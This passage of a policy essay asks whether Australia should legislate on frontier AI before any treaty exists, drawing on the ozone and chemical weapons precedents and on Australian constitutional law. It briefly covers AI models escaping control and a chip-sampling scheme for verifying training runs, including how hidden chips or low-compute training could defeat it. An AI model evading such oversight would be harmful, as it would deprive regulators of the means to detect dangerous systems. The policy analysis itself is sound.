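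The early laws showed that manufacturers could make spray cans without CFCs. They also gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, explains in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that these companies expected stricter rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

For a while, though, the same laws made agreement harder, because each side wanted a treaty that matched what it had already done. Countries that had banned CFCs in spray cans wanted a worldwide ban on that use, while the European Community, which had capped its production capacity, wanted a worldwide cap. In 1985 they could agree only on a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs.

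The United States could justify acting first on the Montreal Protocol because it stood to gain a great deal even if no other country followed. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports the American government's estimates that carrying out the protocol would cost the country US$21 billion and bring Americans benefits of about US$3.6 trillion if other countries joined, or nearly US$1.4 trillion if they did not. The United States could get 38% of the benefit by acting alone because it produced and used so much of the ozone-depleting chemicals.

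Ozone is a good precedent for California, where several frontier developers are based, and for the European Union, which has a large market. It is a weaker one for Australia, whose law would provide very little of the protection against extinction that a treaty could. An Australian law could do much more about incidents on Australian soil, such as the Medicare breach, because a duty to report them would help Australians even if no other country had one. For every country, the precedent is also limited by differences between ozone and AI. Chemists could find substitutes for CFCs and measure ozone from the ground, but AI developers have no safer product that would earn them as much, and no instrument can measure how close a model is to escaping control.

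### Chemical weapons, where the treaty came first

Speakers in a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI, which Westminster Brief published, cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. One peer argued that no nation has an interest in losing control of its military systems, and noted that governments signed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s, when the Cold War threatened annihilation.

Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, but not their manufacture. A working group began to prepare a complete ban in 1980. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, countries started signing in January 1993, and the treaty came into force in 1997. Every member has to pass laws that bind its own citizens and companies. Australia's Parliament did this in 1994, after the text was finished but before the treaty took effect.

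Even in this case some national rules came first. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, several countries restricted exports of the ingredients, but Iraq could buy from whichever country had the loosest controls. In 1985 Australia invited the other countries to meet and align their controls. They became known as the Australia Group, which still coordinates such controls. In 1992 Australia also proposed a compromise text that helped negotiators finish the Chemical Weapons Convention.

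Australia had no chemical weapons and a small chemical industry, so its influence in the Australia Group came from diplomatic work and technical knowledge. The group is a better precedent than PauseAI's preferred examples, the 1982 whaling ban, which Australia supported, and the ozone protocol, which it joined early. Through the group, Australia coordinated other countries' national rules eight years before the chemical weapons treaty was ready to sign. It could also coordinate national rules on AI incident reports or testing methods before a treaty exists.

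The Chemical Weapons Convention itself is harder to copy. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which they no longer thought very useful. But frontier AI is one of the most valuable technologies in the world, and the American government wants more of it. A dangerous model is also harder for inspectors to recognise than a shell full of nerve gas, because it looks like any other file.

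The convention's rules for ordinary chemical factories are closer to what AI would need. Companies declare what they make with certain chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, and inspectors visit to check. Yonadav Shavit (2023) describes an equivalent for AI in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Specialised chips in data centres would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters in their memory. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm which training run produced those parameters, and governments would track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiles.

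Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a random sample of chips. If the run used 1% of a country's registered chips, inspecting 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The system would fail if a country hid its chips from the register, or if developers learned to train dangerous models with very few chips. Hiding chips would be difficult at present because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but the risk of dangerous models being trained with very few chips grows every year.

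### What an early Australian law could contribute

In Australia, a treaty does not create duties for companies until Parliament passes a law to carry it out. If Parliament waited for a treaty, it would still have to write that law and set up a body to enforce it. For chemical weapons, that body is the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which collects companies' declarations and works with international inspectors. An AI safety regulator could do the same for an AI treaty, and it would be more useful if its staff already had several years of experience with developers' documents.

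Other countries may also copy a national rule without a treaty. The peers' debate included the example of a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which in 1984 recommended that scientists stop growing human embryos in the laboratory after 14 days. Britain made this limit law in 1990, and many countries later adopted it. In 2011 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco, and more than 20 have since followed. That law could protect Australian smokers whatever other governments did, so Australia could show that it worked. A law against global dangers from AI would give other countries less to observe, but they could see whether companies reported incidents on time and kept selling in Australia.

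A domestic law would also add to Australia's credibility. Albanese asked other leaders for stronger safeguards while campaigning for a seat on the Security Council, when Australia had no frontier AI law of its own. Dynamic Business reported that the joint select committee wants Australia neither to follow bigger AI players nor to sit on the sidelines. British MPs see a similar link. A report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes a "window of opportunity" for international leadership and also lists the gaps in Britain's own powers.

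The main danger of legislating before a treaty, as the ozone talks show, is that a country may defend its own rules when negotiators need it to compromise. Parliament can reduce this danger by putting the aims in the statute and leaving definitions, reporting forms and test methods to regulations. A minister could then change the regulations to match a treaty without a new Act. The sixth duty, to comply with new standards as the technology changes, could also allow such changes if the bill says so.

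### Whether the Constitution allows a law without a treaty

The Australian Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may legislate. Artificial intelligence is not one of them, so a frontier AI law would have to rely on other subjects in the list. A treaty would widen Parliament's power under one of these, but Parliament probably already has enough power to impose most of the six duties.

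The Constitution's corporations power covers "foreign corporations" as well as trading and financial corporations formed in Australia. In the Work Choices case of 2006, the High Court read the power broadly and upheld a national system of workplace law that relied mainly on it. On the same reasoning, a law that required foreign AI companies to report incidents, publish safety frameworks and give evaluators access would very likely be valid. The power would not by itself cover a partnership, a laboratory that is part of a foreign government, or an individual who publishes an open-weight model.

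Parliament can also make laws about external affairs. The High Court has held that this power extends to conduct outside Australia even where no treaty exists, so it can cover people and organisations overseas that are not corporations. The remaining gap is mostly inside Australia, where an unincorporated research group might fall under neither this power nor the power over corporations. The power over communications might cover the group if it offered its model over the internet, but probably not while it was training the model.

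A treaty could close this gap. In the Tasmanian Dam case of 1983, the High Court decided by four votes to three that Parliament could stop a state government from building a dam because Australia had promised in a treaty to protect World Heritage areas. Without that treaty, the federal government would have had a weaker case for intervening in what was normally a state matter. In 1996 the court added that a law based on a treaty must be reasonably adapted to carrying it out, and that the treaty must be specific enough to show its members what to do.

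The Bletchley and Seoul declarations would probably not meet that standard, since they are political statements without precise obligations. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Australia helped to negotiate and which opened for signature in 2024, is a better candidate. It requires members to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If Australia joined, Parliament could use the convention to support some risk assessment duties, but it contains little specifically about frontier models and largely excludes national security.

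Parliament can base a law on more than one constitutional power. The plain packaging law of 2011 relied partly on an existing tobacco treaty and was written so that it could also operate under other powers, including the corporations power. A frontier AI bill could rest on the corporations power in 2027 and include a part that takes effect only when Australia joins a suitable treaty. If the High Court later struck that part down, the duties on foreign companies would remain in force.
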